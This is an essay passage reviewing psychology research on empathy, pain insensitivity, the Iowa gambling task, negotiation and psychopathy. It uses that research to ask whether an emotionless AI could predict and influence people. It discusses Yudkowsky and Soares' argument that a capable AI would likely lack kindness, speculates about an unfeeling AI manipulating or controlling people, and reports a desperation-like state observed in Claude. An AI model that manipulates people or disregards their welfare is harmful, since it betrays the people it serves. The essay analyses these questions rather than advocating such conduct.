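NK presumably had more than twenty years of ordinary disgust before his stroke, but his memories of it didn't preserve his ability to recognise it in others. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, by contrast, have had no stroke but have almost never felt pain. Psychologists don't usually list pain as an emotion, but Persson and Savulescu chose it as their example when they said that people born without it can't empathise with those who suffer it.

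Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). They gave people with the condition, and a comparison group, several ways of judging how much something hurts:

| What participants judged | How pain-insensitive people did |
|---|---|
| Painful situations described in words | No different from the comparison group |
| Faces expressing pain | Very similar to the comparison group |
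| Videos of painful events, with no visible or audible reaction | Significantly lower and more variable ratings, and less aversion |

People who had never felt pain could read it in a face, and they knew from a description what would hurt. They did worse when they saw only the event and had to infer the victim's reaction. This may be because a verbal description reminds them of what they have heard other people say about burns and broken bones, while a silent video doesn't. One would expect roughly the same weakness in a direct modeller faced with something unfamiliar.

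Some of the patients did much better than others. Those with more emotional empathy, meaning a stronger tendency to respond emotionally to other people, gave higher pain ratings, but the comparison group showed no such link. Danziger and his colleagues concluded that people without a normal experience of pain can still perceive other people's pain and empathise with it, but may greatly underestimate it unless they have enough empathy to compensate.

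That conclusion counts against Persson and Savulescu's claim about pain. But it is also a problem for the other side if the patients filled the gap with other feelings, such as distress at seeing someone upset, because a system without any feelings couldn't do the same. The correlation may instead exist because empathic people had spent their lives paying closer attention to others in pain and had learned more, which a machine could also do.

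Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron followed this up with brain scans in 2009. *Walking a fine line*, a review about empathy in doctors, recounts that watching pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in both groups, regions that are also active when most people are in pain themselves. The Psychologist reports that only in the patients did empathy scores correlate with activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective, and that the researchers thought this might be how the patients compensated. A later review, *Pain suffering and the self*, notes that pain-insensitive people feel distress when they see images of bodily damage. They can still feel the distress that usually comes with pain, even though they lack the sensation.

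Most people sometimes have to understand a feeling they have never had. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, pain researcher Marco Loggia asked how a man can understand menstrual pain. Presumably he listens to what women say about it and thinks of the nearest thing he has felt. A machine without feelings could only use what women say, because it would have no similar experience to draw on.

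### Unnamed feelings and still faces

People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying their own feelings, and may not be able to tell whether they are angry or anxious. Richard Cook and colleagues (2013) tested how well alexithymia explained some autistic people's trouble reading faces. The more alexithymia participants had, the less precisely they identified expressions, while the severity of their autism made no difference. A second experiment found that people with alexithymia could see that two expressions differed but had trouble saying what the expressions meant.

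This correlation fits Goldman's account rather well. Lisa has to classify her own disgust before she can attribute it to John, and someone with alexithymia would struggle to do that. But it also fits the rival account, because someone who doesn't clearly understand the difference between anger and disgust will probably misapply the words to both themselves and other people. Because the finding is only a correlation, it doesn't show which account is right. If the rival account is right, a machine with no feelings might do fine, as long as it had learned to use the concepts properly.

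Theodor Lipps proposed that we see the anger in a face by inwardly imitating it. People with facial paralysis offer a test of this idea because they have ordinary emotions but can't show them on their faces. Bastiaansen and his colleagues found no striking problems with emotion recognition in studies of facial paralysis, including Möbius syndrome, in which people are born unable to move their faces. A later study of people with the same condition reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*.

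Reviewers of that study agreed that imitation probably isn't necessary, since people learn to tell thousands of bird species apart without simulating any of them. But they objected that few simulation theorists had ever said it was necessary, as opposed to helpful. Bastiaansen's group also suggests that the imitation could happen in brain regions that plan movements, without the face itself moving. Philosophers also dispute what facial paralysis shows. Gentry's *Constructing Embodied Emotion with Language* discusses Fred Adams's argument that if our concepts are made of simulated sensations and movements, people with certain impairments should be worse at sorting things into categories. Facial paralysis matters less than the other conditions to the question of whether emotions are necessary, because people with it still have all their feelings.

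### Calm people predicting upset people

Anyone can temporarily lack a feeling that someone else has. The economist George Loewenstein and others have studied this as the "hot-cold empathy gap". People in a "cold" state, who are calm, full or comfortable, tend to underestimate how much a "hot" state such as fear, craving or pain will change their own and other people's behavior.

Three experiments give the flavour of this research:

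- **Fear of embarrassment.** Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) asked people to predict whether others would mime or dance in public for money. They overestimated how many would, and the error was larger when the predictors faced only a hypothetical choice about performing themselves than when they faced a real one.
- **Craving.** Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) asked smokers how much they would value a cigarette at a later session, when they would be craving one. Smokers who weren't craving at the time guessed too low. Those who were craving did not.
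- **Pain.** Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) asked people whether particular interrogation methods amounted to torture. People who were feeling a mild version of the pain involved were more likely to say yes, and a further experiment traced the difference to underestimation by those who weren't in pain.

All of these people were capable of the emotion in question. The smokers had craved cigarettes many times, yet they still misjudged the craving when they were an hour or a day away from it. Likewise, a clerk who has often been furious with retailers may underestimate how furious the woman with the washing machine is if he is having a pleasant morning. So the people we compare an unfeeling machine to often get little help from their own feelings.

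The same experiments also support the shared-feeling view. Smokers who were craving predicted better than those who weren't, although both groups knew the same facts about cigarettes. They apparently learned something from craving that they hadn't learned from memory or general knowledge. A machine that never enters such states might always be at the same disadvantage as the smokers who weren't craving.

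As in the ultimatum game, a machine without emotions would predict badly if it assumed people shared its indifference. But if it had data on how many people had agreed to dance before, it wouldn't need to have felt embarrassment. The gap between what people predict and what others do is fairly regular, and regular errors are the easiest kind to correct from data.

People in a hot state, such as thirst, can also misjudge what others feel. In an earlier experiment, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. People who had just exercised, and were presumably thirsty, were more likely to think that thirst would bother the hikers most. They used their own state as evidence about strangers who didn't share it.

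### Imagining and asking

People who have the right emotions but don't always use them might read others more accurately if they tried harder. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested this in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking*. They first described some of the tests to 336 people online, and about two thirds expected participants to be more accurate if they imagined themselves in the other person's place.

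Telling people to imagine being someone else did not make them more accurate overall at judging that person. In 15 experiments, participants judged emotions from faces, eyes and postures, or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. Those given the instructions took longer and reported more difficulty, so they seem to have tried, but overall they were slightly less accurate than people without the instructions, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In one experiment with 80 participants, the average score on a test of 24 faces was 17.4 with the instructions and 18.9 without them. One of the three fake-smile experiments went significantly the other way. Nine more experiments asked people to predict the tastes and opinions of partners and strangers, or the views of the other person in a role-played performance appraisal, and again found no reliable benefit.

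The last experiment added the option of asking. It recruited 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how far the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and others spent the five minutes asking about the statements:

| What the predictor did | Answers exactly right, out of 20 | Answers they thought were right |
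|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about all 20 statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Random guessing would get about three answers right, and people who had been with their partners for a decade got around two more than that. Asking their partners added nearly four more. The difference between imagining the partner's perspective and using any strategy wasn't statistically significant on this measure, but it was on another, which counted how far off each prediction was. Predictors who asked about only half the statements improved only on that half. They had learned particular facts about their partners, and there is no sign that they had become better at taking their partners' perspective.

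These experiments support direct modelling, but they don't test whether emotions are useful. Everyone in the comparison groups had emotions and may have used them without being told to. The experiments show that deliberately making an extra effort to imagine doesn't help much, but people could still be simulating others effortlessly all the time. Many of the tasks also had little to do with strong feelings.

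Other experiments give better evidence that sharing a feeling helps people read it. In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, participants predicted how a stranger had reacted emotionally to 50 pictures, either by watching the stranger's face or by looking at the pictures themselves. Looking at the pictures worked better, and people underestimated how much better. The pictures gave participants feelings that were usually close to the stranger's, so they didn't have to imagine them. A machine without emotions can't use that method. It would need to know how people had reacted to similar pictures, or ask the stranger. *Through a Looking Glass Darkly*, a review of research on reading minds, calls asking the most widely effective way to become more accurate.

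### How far the comparison goes

Each of these people lacks one kind of feeling but has many others. SM can be happy or angry, and someone who has never felt pain can still feel grief or dread. If they understand the missing feeling partly by comparing it with the ones they have, their success doesn't carry over to a system that has no feelings to compare it with. Testing a person who had never felt anything would be more informative, but there is no such person to test, and anyone like that would probably have other problems that made the results hard to interpret.

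Patients who can't feel pain also grew up among people who can. A child with the condition sees other children fall over and cry, and has parents who explain, no doubt often, what is dangerous. By adulthood that child has had thousands of chances to learn about other people's pain. A machine might learn much the same from human writing and video. An AI that had learned only from subjects like physics and chess would not, and studying these patients doesn't show how well it would read people's feelings.

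In other ways, the comparison is unfair to machines. An injury or disease can damage attention along with emotion, as it seems to have done to SM, and a system built without emotions need not have that problem. The patients also had to learn about the missing feeling from the people they met in one lifetime. Nearly all these studies test whether someone can name or rate a feeling, often from a photograph, rather than predict what it will make a person do. SM could describe how frightened people behave, so she might have been reasonably good at predicting their behavior even before anyone told her to look at the eyes.

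## Are emotions accidents of evolution that another mind could do without?

SM and the patients who can't feel pain each lost, or never had, one part of an otherwise human mind. The modelling view is about minds that never had any of the parts, and its supporters often call human emotions an accident of evolution. That can mean at least three things:

- **Emotions are useless.** They do nothing for the creatures that have them.
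- **Emotions are replaceable.** They do useful work, but something else could do the same work.
- **Emotions are local.** Their work needs doing only in creatures with bodies and ancestors like ours.

Hardly anyone now defends the claim that emotions are useless. *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (Oatley and Johnson-Laird, 1987) traces a similar claim to Charles Darwin, who concluded in 1872 that emotional expressions are a kind of neural accident, left over from evolution or childhood habits. The paper suggests he might have mentioned the faces people make on the telephone, which the listener can't see. But Darwin's conclusion was about expressions, and an emotion such as fear can be useful even when the expression that accompanies it is not. In 1895 the philosopher John Dewey described emotions themselves as disturbances that occur when old habits no longer suit the situation.

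Some parts of emotional life could be useless even if most of it isn't. Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, distinguish adaptations, which natural selection built because they worked, from by-products of adaptations and random noise. They count sexual jealousy as an adaptation, but say physical damage from stress is arguably a by-product and extreme shyness is probably noise.

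Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "accident" narrowly. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to their book, the "glorious accident" is that people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. They think this is a side effect of using one's own brain to predict other people. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that emotions in general have "a useful (and sometimes critical) role in the human brain".

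Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes sound as if they think emotions are specific to our species' history. They call friendship a distant echo of our ancestors' need for allies, and romantic love an echo of how our species mates. But those claims are about where the feelings came from, and an AI that has to deal with other agents might need allies too.

Their argument requires only that emotions be replaceable. If something else can serve the same functions at least as well, a very capable AI could lack human emotions, however useful those emotions are to us. They think it probably will lack them, because a mind can be effective in an enormous number of ways and an AI is unlikely to end up with ours. This is less obvious for language models, which learn from human writing. They also allow that such models might come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did.

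### Curiosity without the feeling

Yudkowsky and Soares use curiosity as their main example. They argue that an AI without it could still investigate things and avoid missing something important, because a mind can estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be and seek it out when it is worth the effort.

Suppose the woman with the washing machine has turned down the voucher. A replacement machine would cost the retailer £250 and a refund £400. If the system offers a replacement and she doesn't want one, she'll go to her bank, which will take back the £400 and charge the retailer another £100. The system thinks there is a 50% chance that she'd accept the replacement:

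- If it offers the replacement straight away, the average cost is 0.5 × £250 + 0.5 × £500 = £375.
- If it asks what she'd prefer and does that, the average cost is 0.5 × £250 + 0.5 × £400 = £325.

Her answer is therefore worth £50 to the retailer. If there is more than about a 29% chance that one more question will make her go straight to the bank, the system shouldn't ask it. The system can calculate this without being curious about her.

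This case was easy because there were only two possible answers and each could be given a value. But nobody can list everything that an odd patch of soil might turn out to be. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could generalise from past cases in which curiosity proved useful. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, for instance, but look into discoloured soil only when that takes little effort. That is a reasonable answer, although the mind would then be following a learned rule of thumb, which is rather closer to an instinct than to a calculation, without the pleasure of finding things out.

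They doubt that an AI would want to add the pleasure of curiosity. You open car doors because you want to get into cars, and you wouldn't take a pill that made you love opening them. They also think human curiosity works imperfectly, since people were long satisfied with Thor as the explanation for lightning, and many students find the real explanation boring.

They treat other feelings the same way. A mind that never gets bored can still decide how long to try new things before settling on the best one it has found. In an older essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky calls human boredom "just a particular algorithm that evolution coughed out into us". Instead of feeling pain, a mind can lower its estimate of how well an action works and plan accordingly.

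These examples show that some minds could manage without some emotions, but not that calculation is usually better. Calculating takes time, and an agent in the real world often has to act before it has finished. The best arguments that emotions serve a necessary function start from that problem.

### Interrupting one goal for another

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, tried to explain why people behave so differently from the single-minded programs of the 1960s. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) treats the mind as a processor that has many needs but can attend to only a few things at once. One way to handle those needs is to queue them. If you get hungry while writing a letter, you finish the letter and then eat, which works as long as hunger starts well before starvation.

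Queuing fails when something can't wait, such as a flying stone. So Simon argues that the mind also needs an interrupt system, a part that keeps checking for urgent events while the rest works and can make the rest stop. The urgent event can be a loud noise, a bodily need such as thirst, or a memory that sets off anxiety. Simon identifies emotion with this interruption and largely ignores bodily arousal and feelings, which he thinks come afterwards.

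Very little of the argument depends on having a human body. Any agent with several goals, limited attention and deadlines has the problem that interrupts solve. Simon argues that processes which depend on one another need a coordinator, and that the coordinator has to take things in order. By this reasoning, an AI would still have the problem if it ran thousands of such processes in parallel, with one watching each goal. A customer-service system can watch a million chats at once, but it still has to decide which reply each customer gets next.

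But an interrupt needn't be much like fear. EPAM, an early program that simulated people memorizing lists, had an interrupt that nobody would call fear. Simon mentions that the program could already stop learning one syllable when the next appeared.

Simon also argues that other people make us so emotional because they are the most active and important part of our surroundings, so they constantly interrupt us. A salesman finds his customers less stressful as he gets better at predicting them. If Simon is right, emotion serves partly to deal with what we failed to predict, and a very good predictor of people would need less of it.

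### Fear as a setting for the whole mind

After an interruption, the mind has to reorganise itself. Tooby and Cosmides (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, see the mind as a set of specialised programs that would interfere with each other if they all ran at once. Starting the programs for falling asleep while a lion was stalking you, for example, would be disastrous. They think emotions are higher-level programs that switch the others on or off, or change their settings.

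The main example is the fear of being stalked at night. You hear creaks and rustles you'd normally ignore, and you need less evidence before reacting, so you notice more real threats but also have more false alarms. You stop feeling hungry or thinking about tomorrow. A closet begins to look like a hiding place, and you try to remember the location of a tree you once climbed. Blood leaves your stomach, and your heart rate changes.

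Oatley and Johnson-Laird have a similar theory. A crude signal with no content spreads through the mind like a hormone and puts it into one of a few modes. The signal saves time because the mind doesn't have to reason about what to do. It also keeps the mind in that mode after the event that triggered it is over, which a bare interrupt wouldn't do. On their account, anger occurs when something blocks a plan that a person is carrying out, and it makes them try harder or attack.

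The claim that emotions are local seems to be true of some components of fear and false of others. An AI that guards a computer network might do well to lower its threshold for alarm during an attack, drop less urgent jobs and search its records for similar attacks. But fear also draws blood away from a person's stomach, and an AI has no use for that response because it has no stomach or blood.

Tooby and Cosmides call an emotion a bet because it prepares the mind and body in whatever way worked best, on average, in our ancestors' circumstances. They argue that violence against a sexual rival benefited our ancestors often enough that jealousy still prepares people for it, although it is now likely to lead to prison. An engineer building a mind for the present would presumably prepare it to respond differently.

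In 2000 they also argued that emotions are probably very well engineered, partly because no machine could match evolved designs for tasks such as vision and understanding speech. Machines have since improved enormously at both. Emotions may still be well designed for the problems our ancestors faced, but the comparison with machines no longer gives much reason to think that engineers couldn't achieve the same results another way.

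### Elliot and the four decks

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made the best-known case that good decisions depend on emotion. His patient Elliot, a businessman, had frontal lobe damage from a brain tumour and subsequent surgery. Nerantzi recounts that Elliot became emotionally numb, took irrational risks, couldn't wait for rewards and got stuck on trivial decisions, such as when to see a doctor. Damasio suspected that Elliot's cold-blooded reasoning stopped him from giving different values to different options, which made his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat".

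Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When people consider an option, they have an emotional reaction shaped by how similar choices turned out before, and that reaction, or the brain's representation of it, marks the option as good or bad. The marker can be a conscious gut feeling, or it can work unnoticed.

Damasio's group tested this with the Iowa gambling task, in which players get $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. They don't know how long the game will last or when a card will cost them money. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, give the totals, and *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the individual cards:

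| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in each ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The bad decks look better at first. After eight cards from deck B, a player has won $800 and lost nothing, but the ninth card costs $1,250.

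In 1997 the group reported how healthy players and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, played the game. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, in the five seconds before each choice, and asked the players from time to time what they knew. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about card 50 and could explain the game by about card 80. The group reported that these players began to sweat before risky choices, and to prefer the good decks, before they had a hunch. The patients didn't sweat in advance and chose badly. Several of them kept choosing from the bad decks after working out which ones they were.

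If this is right, a mind without emotional signals could know what to do and still not do it. An AI with Elliot's problem wouldn't be much good at controlling people, even if it had perfect knowledge of them.

### What the players knew

The psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that healthy players knew more than they had told the Iowa researchers, who had asked only broad questions, such as what they knew about the game. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Maia and McClelland gave the original questions to 20 students and more specific ones to another 20. The second group rated each deck, estimated what it would pay, and said which one they'd pick if they had to stay with it for the rest of the game. They answered after the first 20 cards and then after every ten.

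Most of the second group could identify a good deck every time the researchers asked. Maia and McClelland counted a deck as good if it had paid that player well so far, because the $100 decks are ahead early in the game. Players described the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland (2005) later added that by card 50, at least 80% of them knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. So healthy players may have chosen well because they knew which decks were better, without needing any unconscious signal.

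Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis was always mainly about how emotional signals help people act on what they know, not about unconscious knowledge. The patients who understood the game but played badly are still the best evidence for it. Maia and McClelland didn't test any patients or measure skin conductance, so their experiment couldn't show whether emotional signals help people act on what they know.

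In another experiment, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah changed the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and patients with the same kind of brain damage then did about as well as healthy people. Maia and McClelland point out that patients who lacked markers should have had trouble with those decks too. The patients may instead have trouble changing their minds about something that used to pay. Bechara's group thinks changing one's mind also requires an emotional signal to stop, but that doesn't explain why the patients managed with the reordered decks.

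The evidence from sweating has also weakened. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes an experiment by Fernie and Tunney in which people played the Iowa game well, although their skin conductance before each choice didn't distinguish the good decks from the bad at any stage. The paper's own tests, on a task whose payoffs changed over time, didn't support the hypothesis either. None of this disproves the hypothesis, as Maia and McClelland themselves say, but it is no longer safe to say experiments have shown that good decisions depend on bodily feelings.

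Even if Damasio is right about people, a machine can play this game without such markers. Suppose a program takes ten cards from each deck and then sticks with the deck that has the best average. It breaks even on the first 40 cards and gains an average of $25 on each of the other 60, so it finishes $1,500 ahead. It can rank the decks without emotion because it has a number for each and a rule to pick the highest. Elliot's case suggests that a decision-maker needs some way to value its options, and that in people emotion may provide it. But what happened to Elliot is like draining the blood from a human arm, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Human Values Are Contingent* that a robot arm works perfectly well without blood.

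The four decks are much simpler than Elliot's life. A program can average ten cards from each deck, but nobody can try each possible career ten times, so even a machine may need shortcuts outside the laboratory.

### Emotion-like shortcuts for machines

*Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) proposes giving machines shortcuts modelled on emotions. An AI could store each memory with an emotional tag, such as a list of numbers for how much fear, anger or joy went with the event. When something new happens, the AI looks for similar memories and applies their tags to the new situation. It combines these tags with signals about its current needs to make some actions more likely than others. A slower reasoning stage can then check the suggested action before the AI acts.

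The retailer's system might attach a tag resembling fear to past chats that ended with a complaint to the bank. When the woman starts typing in capitals, her chat resembles those, and the system becomes less likely to ask for the serial number again. It does this without working out her state of mind or the consequences of each possible reply. It also needn't feel anything, and Borotschnig stresses that his design is too simple for feeling to be likely.

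He presents the design as a thought experiment and reports no tests of it. He warns that such shortcuts can mislead an AI when its surroundings change quickly or when someone is working against it. For example, a customer who learned that capital letters got quick refunds could type in capitals every time.

By 2026 there was some evidence that a language model had acquired states of roughly this kind without anyone designing them. According to The Transmitter, a pattern that Anthropic's researchers associate with desperation became active in Claude when it noticed that it had used much of its computing budget, and Claude then reasoned that it needed to be efficient. That looks a lot like a response to one of Simon's urgent needs. But Claude learned from human writing, so its case doesn't show whether a mind with no human examples would develop anything similar.

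### Predicting creatures with accidental emotions

Even if human emotions are replaceable and largely specific to our species, an AI would still need to take them into account to predict people. English spelling is full of historical accidents, but anyone who wants to read English has to learn it. In the ultimatum game, ignoring people's anger at unfair offers cost players money, whether or not some other species would have got angry.

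Accidental emotions may be harder to predict than inevitable ones. If every capable mind had to have jealousy, an AI would have it too and could use its own as a rough guide to ours. It could perhaps also work out from general principles what jealousy must be like. But if jealousy evolved to suit conditions that no longer exist, an AI that asks what would benefit a jealous man today will expect him to walk away and will sometimes be badly wrong, so it has to learn about jealousy from people who have it.

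Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI has to learn a model of humans from scratch. If our emotions are accidents of evolution, an AI is less likely to share them and so has more to learn about them, which makes the modelling view more dependent on data.

An AI may also have emotion-like states but learn very little about ours from them. Simon's argument is a reason for an AI to have interrupts, but they might respond to a failing server or a shortage of memory. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect that if an AI's drives are messy, they'll be messy in different ways from a human's. Such states might help a little. An AI that tries harder when something blocks its plan has a rough model of why the customer persists when the retailer blocks her plan to have clean clothes. But that model wouldn't lead it to expect someone to turn down $2 to punish a stranger, or to suspect that a reputation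 for getting angry might be worth more than the $2.

Whether emotions are accidents matters more for how an AI will treat people than for how well it predicts them. An AI can learn from data to predict when people will wince at each other's injuries without acquiring any tendency to wince itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even evolved aliens might lack a general kindness, for example if they formed alliances only with relatives or by explicit agreement. They say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think an AI trained to solve problems and predict human text is much less likely to develop such kindness by itself. These are guesses, since humans are the only species we know of that has argued about kindness to strangers.

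## Does feeling with people help or hinder someone who wants to influence them?

Feelings might matter more for influencing people than for predicting them. A clerk who feels for the woman with the washing machine may sound sincere when he apologises, which would help persuade her to accept the £40 voucher. Or his sympathy may lead him to give her the £400. Experiments on bargaining offer some evidence about which is more likely.

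### Considering the other side's thoughts or feelings

*Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) reports three studies with business students. In the first two, pairs of students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But the seller wanted the money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers for the station. Pairs that discovered this could agree on a lower price plus a job for the seller.

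In the first study, 35 pairs negotiated and filled in a personality questionnaire a week later. Pairs who said they tended to consider other people's viewpoints were more likely to find the deal. Pairs with more empathy were somewhat less likely to find it, though that could have been due to chance.

In the second study, which had 76 pairs, the researchers told one group of buyers to try to understand what the seller was thinking and another to try to understand what the seller was feeling. A control group just focused on their own role.

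| Buyer's instructions | Pairs that made a deal | Seller's satisfaction with treatment (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on your own role | 39% | 5.0 |
| Consider the seller's feelings | 54% | 6.3 |
| Consider the seller's thoughts | 76% | 5.7 |

Buyers who considered the seller's thoughts made significantly more deals than the control group. They also made deals more often than buyers who considered the seller's feelings (76% versus 54%), but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Sellers were happiest with the buyers who had considered their feelings, and all the differences in satisfaction were significant.

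In the third study, 73 pairs played a recruiter and a job candidate who had to settle eight issues, each worth points. The bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate but only 1,600 to the recruiter, and for holidays it was the other way round. If points rise evenly and the two compromise halfway on both issues, each gets 2,800. If each gives way on the issue that matters less to them, each gets 4,000. Only the recruiters received special instructions:

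| Recruiter's instructions | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on your own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 |
| Consider the candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 |
| Consider the candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 |

When recruiters considered the candidates' feelings, candidates ended up with 1,173 more points than in the control group and recruiters with 423 fewer, though only the candidates' change was significant. When recruiters considered their thoughts instead, both sides gained.

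These results suggest that feeling for someone can make a negotiator concede too much. Galinsky and colleagues cite experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. People who felt empathy for their partner tended to cooperate even when they knew the partner had already betrayed them. In a study that Persson and Savulescu mention, most people who read about one woman waiting for medical treatment chose to move her ahead of patients in greater need. An empathic person is therefore easier to influence, at least for someone who knows which stories will arouse their empathy.

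The evidence that thoughts are a better guide than feelings is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the petrol station study, the instructions about thoughts told buyers to consider the seller's "interests and purposes", which is close to telling them where to find the solution. In the recruiter study, the instructions didn't include that hint, and the totals for thoughts and feelings weren't significantly different. No one seems to have published a direct replication. Trötschel, Hüffmeier and colleagues (2011) made the related prediction that people who take the other side's perspective will avoid deadlock by trading concessions on issues they care about less.

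All of these students had emotions, so the studies compare people who paid attention to different things, rather than people with and without feelings. The part of the paper most relevant to an unfeeling AI is a guess at the end that negotiators would do best if they considered the thoughts of an opponent who already felt empathy for them. None of the experiments tested that pairing, but it roughly describes a system without feelings negotiating with someone who has grown fond of it.

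Empathy may also keep people from using some tactics. *Moral Emotions & Unethical Bargaining* reports two studies in which more empathic people disapproved more of lying to opponents and of faking emotions to manipulate them. People more inclined to take others' perspectives did not. The studies measured approval, not behavior, but they suggest that a negotiator who understands the other side and feels nothing for it has more tactics to choose from.

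### Are psychopaths good at reading people?

Many people think psychopaths feel almost nothing for others but read them perfectly and get whatever they want from them. If that is right, a manipulator loses nothing by not sharing people's feelings. Nerantzi accepts part of this view, citing research that found deficits in psychopaths' affective empathy but not their cognitive empathy. She also points out that conning people requires some sensitivity to social cues.

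*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies of 7,463 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits were slightly worse at working out what others think or feel. The tests asked, for example, what a character in a story believed, or whether someone had committed a faux pas. The correlation between psychopathic traits and scores was −0.126. If both follow a normal distribution, someone in the more psychopathic half of the population has about a 46% chance of scoring in the better half on the test, compared with 54% for everyone else. Schizophrenia has a far stronger correlation with poor performance, about 0.5.

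The review left out tests of emotion recognition, but it mentions an earlier meta-analysis that found people with more psychopathic traits also tend to have some difficulty recognising emotions, including ones other than fear and sadness.

Individual studies often find no deficit in mind-reading, probably because most are too small to detect one this size. Song and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 388 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Some tests are also too easy to show much difference. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks on a test of working out what people believe, but the comparison boys averaged 13.93 out of 14.

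Gillespie and Abu-Akel, in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, found an advantage instead. They gave 92 healthy adults a film-based test, and those who scored higher on meanness, a trait that includes callousness, were less likely to read too much into what the characters did. Dolan (2025), in *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability. One result was particularly surprising*, describes the finding as a possible sign of a clearer but emotionally disengaged view of others. This is one small study, but a clerk who worries about what every customer thinks of him could well read too much into their behavior.

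Most people with psychopathy aren't criminals. Song and colleagues give estimates of its prevalence ranging from about 1% to 4.5% of adults in general and from 10% to 35% of prisoners. Studies of prisoners usually involve more extreme cases and leave out anyone who never got caught. Even so, the results don't show that prisoners with psychopathy are especially bad at reading people. The correlation between psychopathy and the ability to read people was −0.17 in community samples and wasn't clearly different from zero in samples from prisons and clinics. The difference between the two kinds of sample wasn't significant.

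Psychopaths are weak evidence against the modelling view. If people could easily learn to make up for missing feelings, adults with psychopathic traits should have caught up after decades of practice. Song and colleagues found a similar deficit in adults and children with these traits, and no sign that they develop another way of understanding minds as they grow up. But the deficit is small, and psychopaths may have lacked the interest to learn more about other people rather than the ability.

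### Automatic and deliberate perspective-taking

Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers (2018) looked at whether psychopaths take other people's perspectives without being asked. They showed male prisoners pictures of a human figure and some dots. Sometimes the prisoners had to say how many dots they could see themselves, and sometimes how many the figure could see.

Most people are slower to report how many dots they see if the avatar sees a different number. They seem to take its perspective into account even though it doesn't matter for the answer. The psychopathic prisoners did not show this slowing, but they could report the avatar's view accurately when the task required it (Medical Xpress, 2018). Baskin-Sommers concluded that psychopaths seem able to consider others' thoughts only when they have a specific goal. Prisoners who were less affected by the avatar's view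 tended to have more assault charges.

*Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, discusses how psychopaths might benefit from taking someone's perspective selectively. They can use that perspective to manipulate the person, and ignore it when it would only make them notice the harm they are doing. A clerk like this could work out that the woman needs clean clothes for her baby if that helped him sell her the voucher, but otherwise he might not think about the baby.

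But the dot task may not measure perspective-taking. Jones and Waller (2020) point out in *Investigating the Operationalization of Spontaneous Perspective-Taking* that people also slow down when an arrow replaces the avatar, even though an arrow has no perspective. The prisoners may instead have been good at ignoring things irrelevant to their task.

Questionnaire results fit the idea that psychopaths don't fully use their ability to take other people's perspectives. *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, another meta-analysis, found a correlation of −0.22 between psychopathy and perspective-taking, which is stronger than the correlation with test scores. Tests measure what people can do when asked, while these questionnaires ask what they usually do. If this explanation is right, it gives little reason to expect the same weakness in a machine, since a company could have its system estimate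 every customer's state of mind after every message, whether or not the estimate turned out to be useful.

### Do psychopaths get what they want?

Researchers have paid more attention to how well psychopaths read minds than to how well they manipulate people. The second question is also harder to answer because the definition of psychopathy includes being manipulative. The 20 items of the standard checklist, which Nerantzi lists, include superficial charm, pathological lying and conning. Someone who constantly tries to con people can therefore score highly without being good at it.

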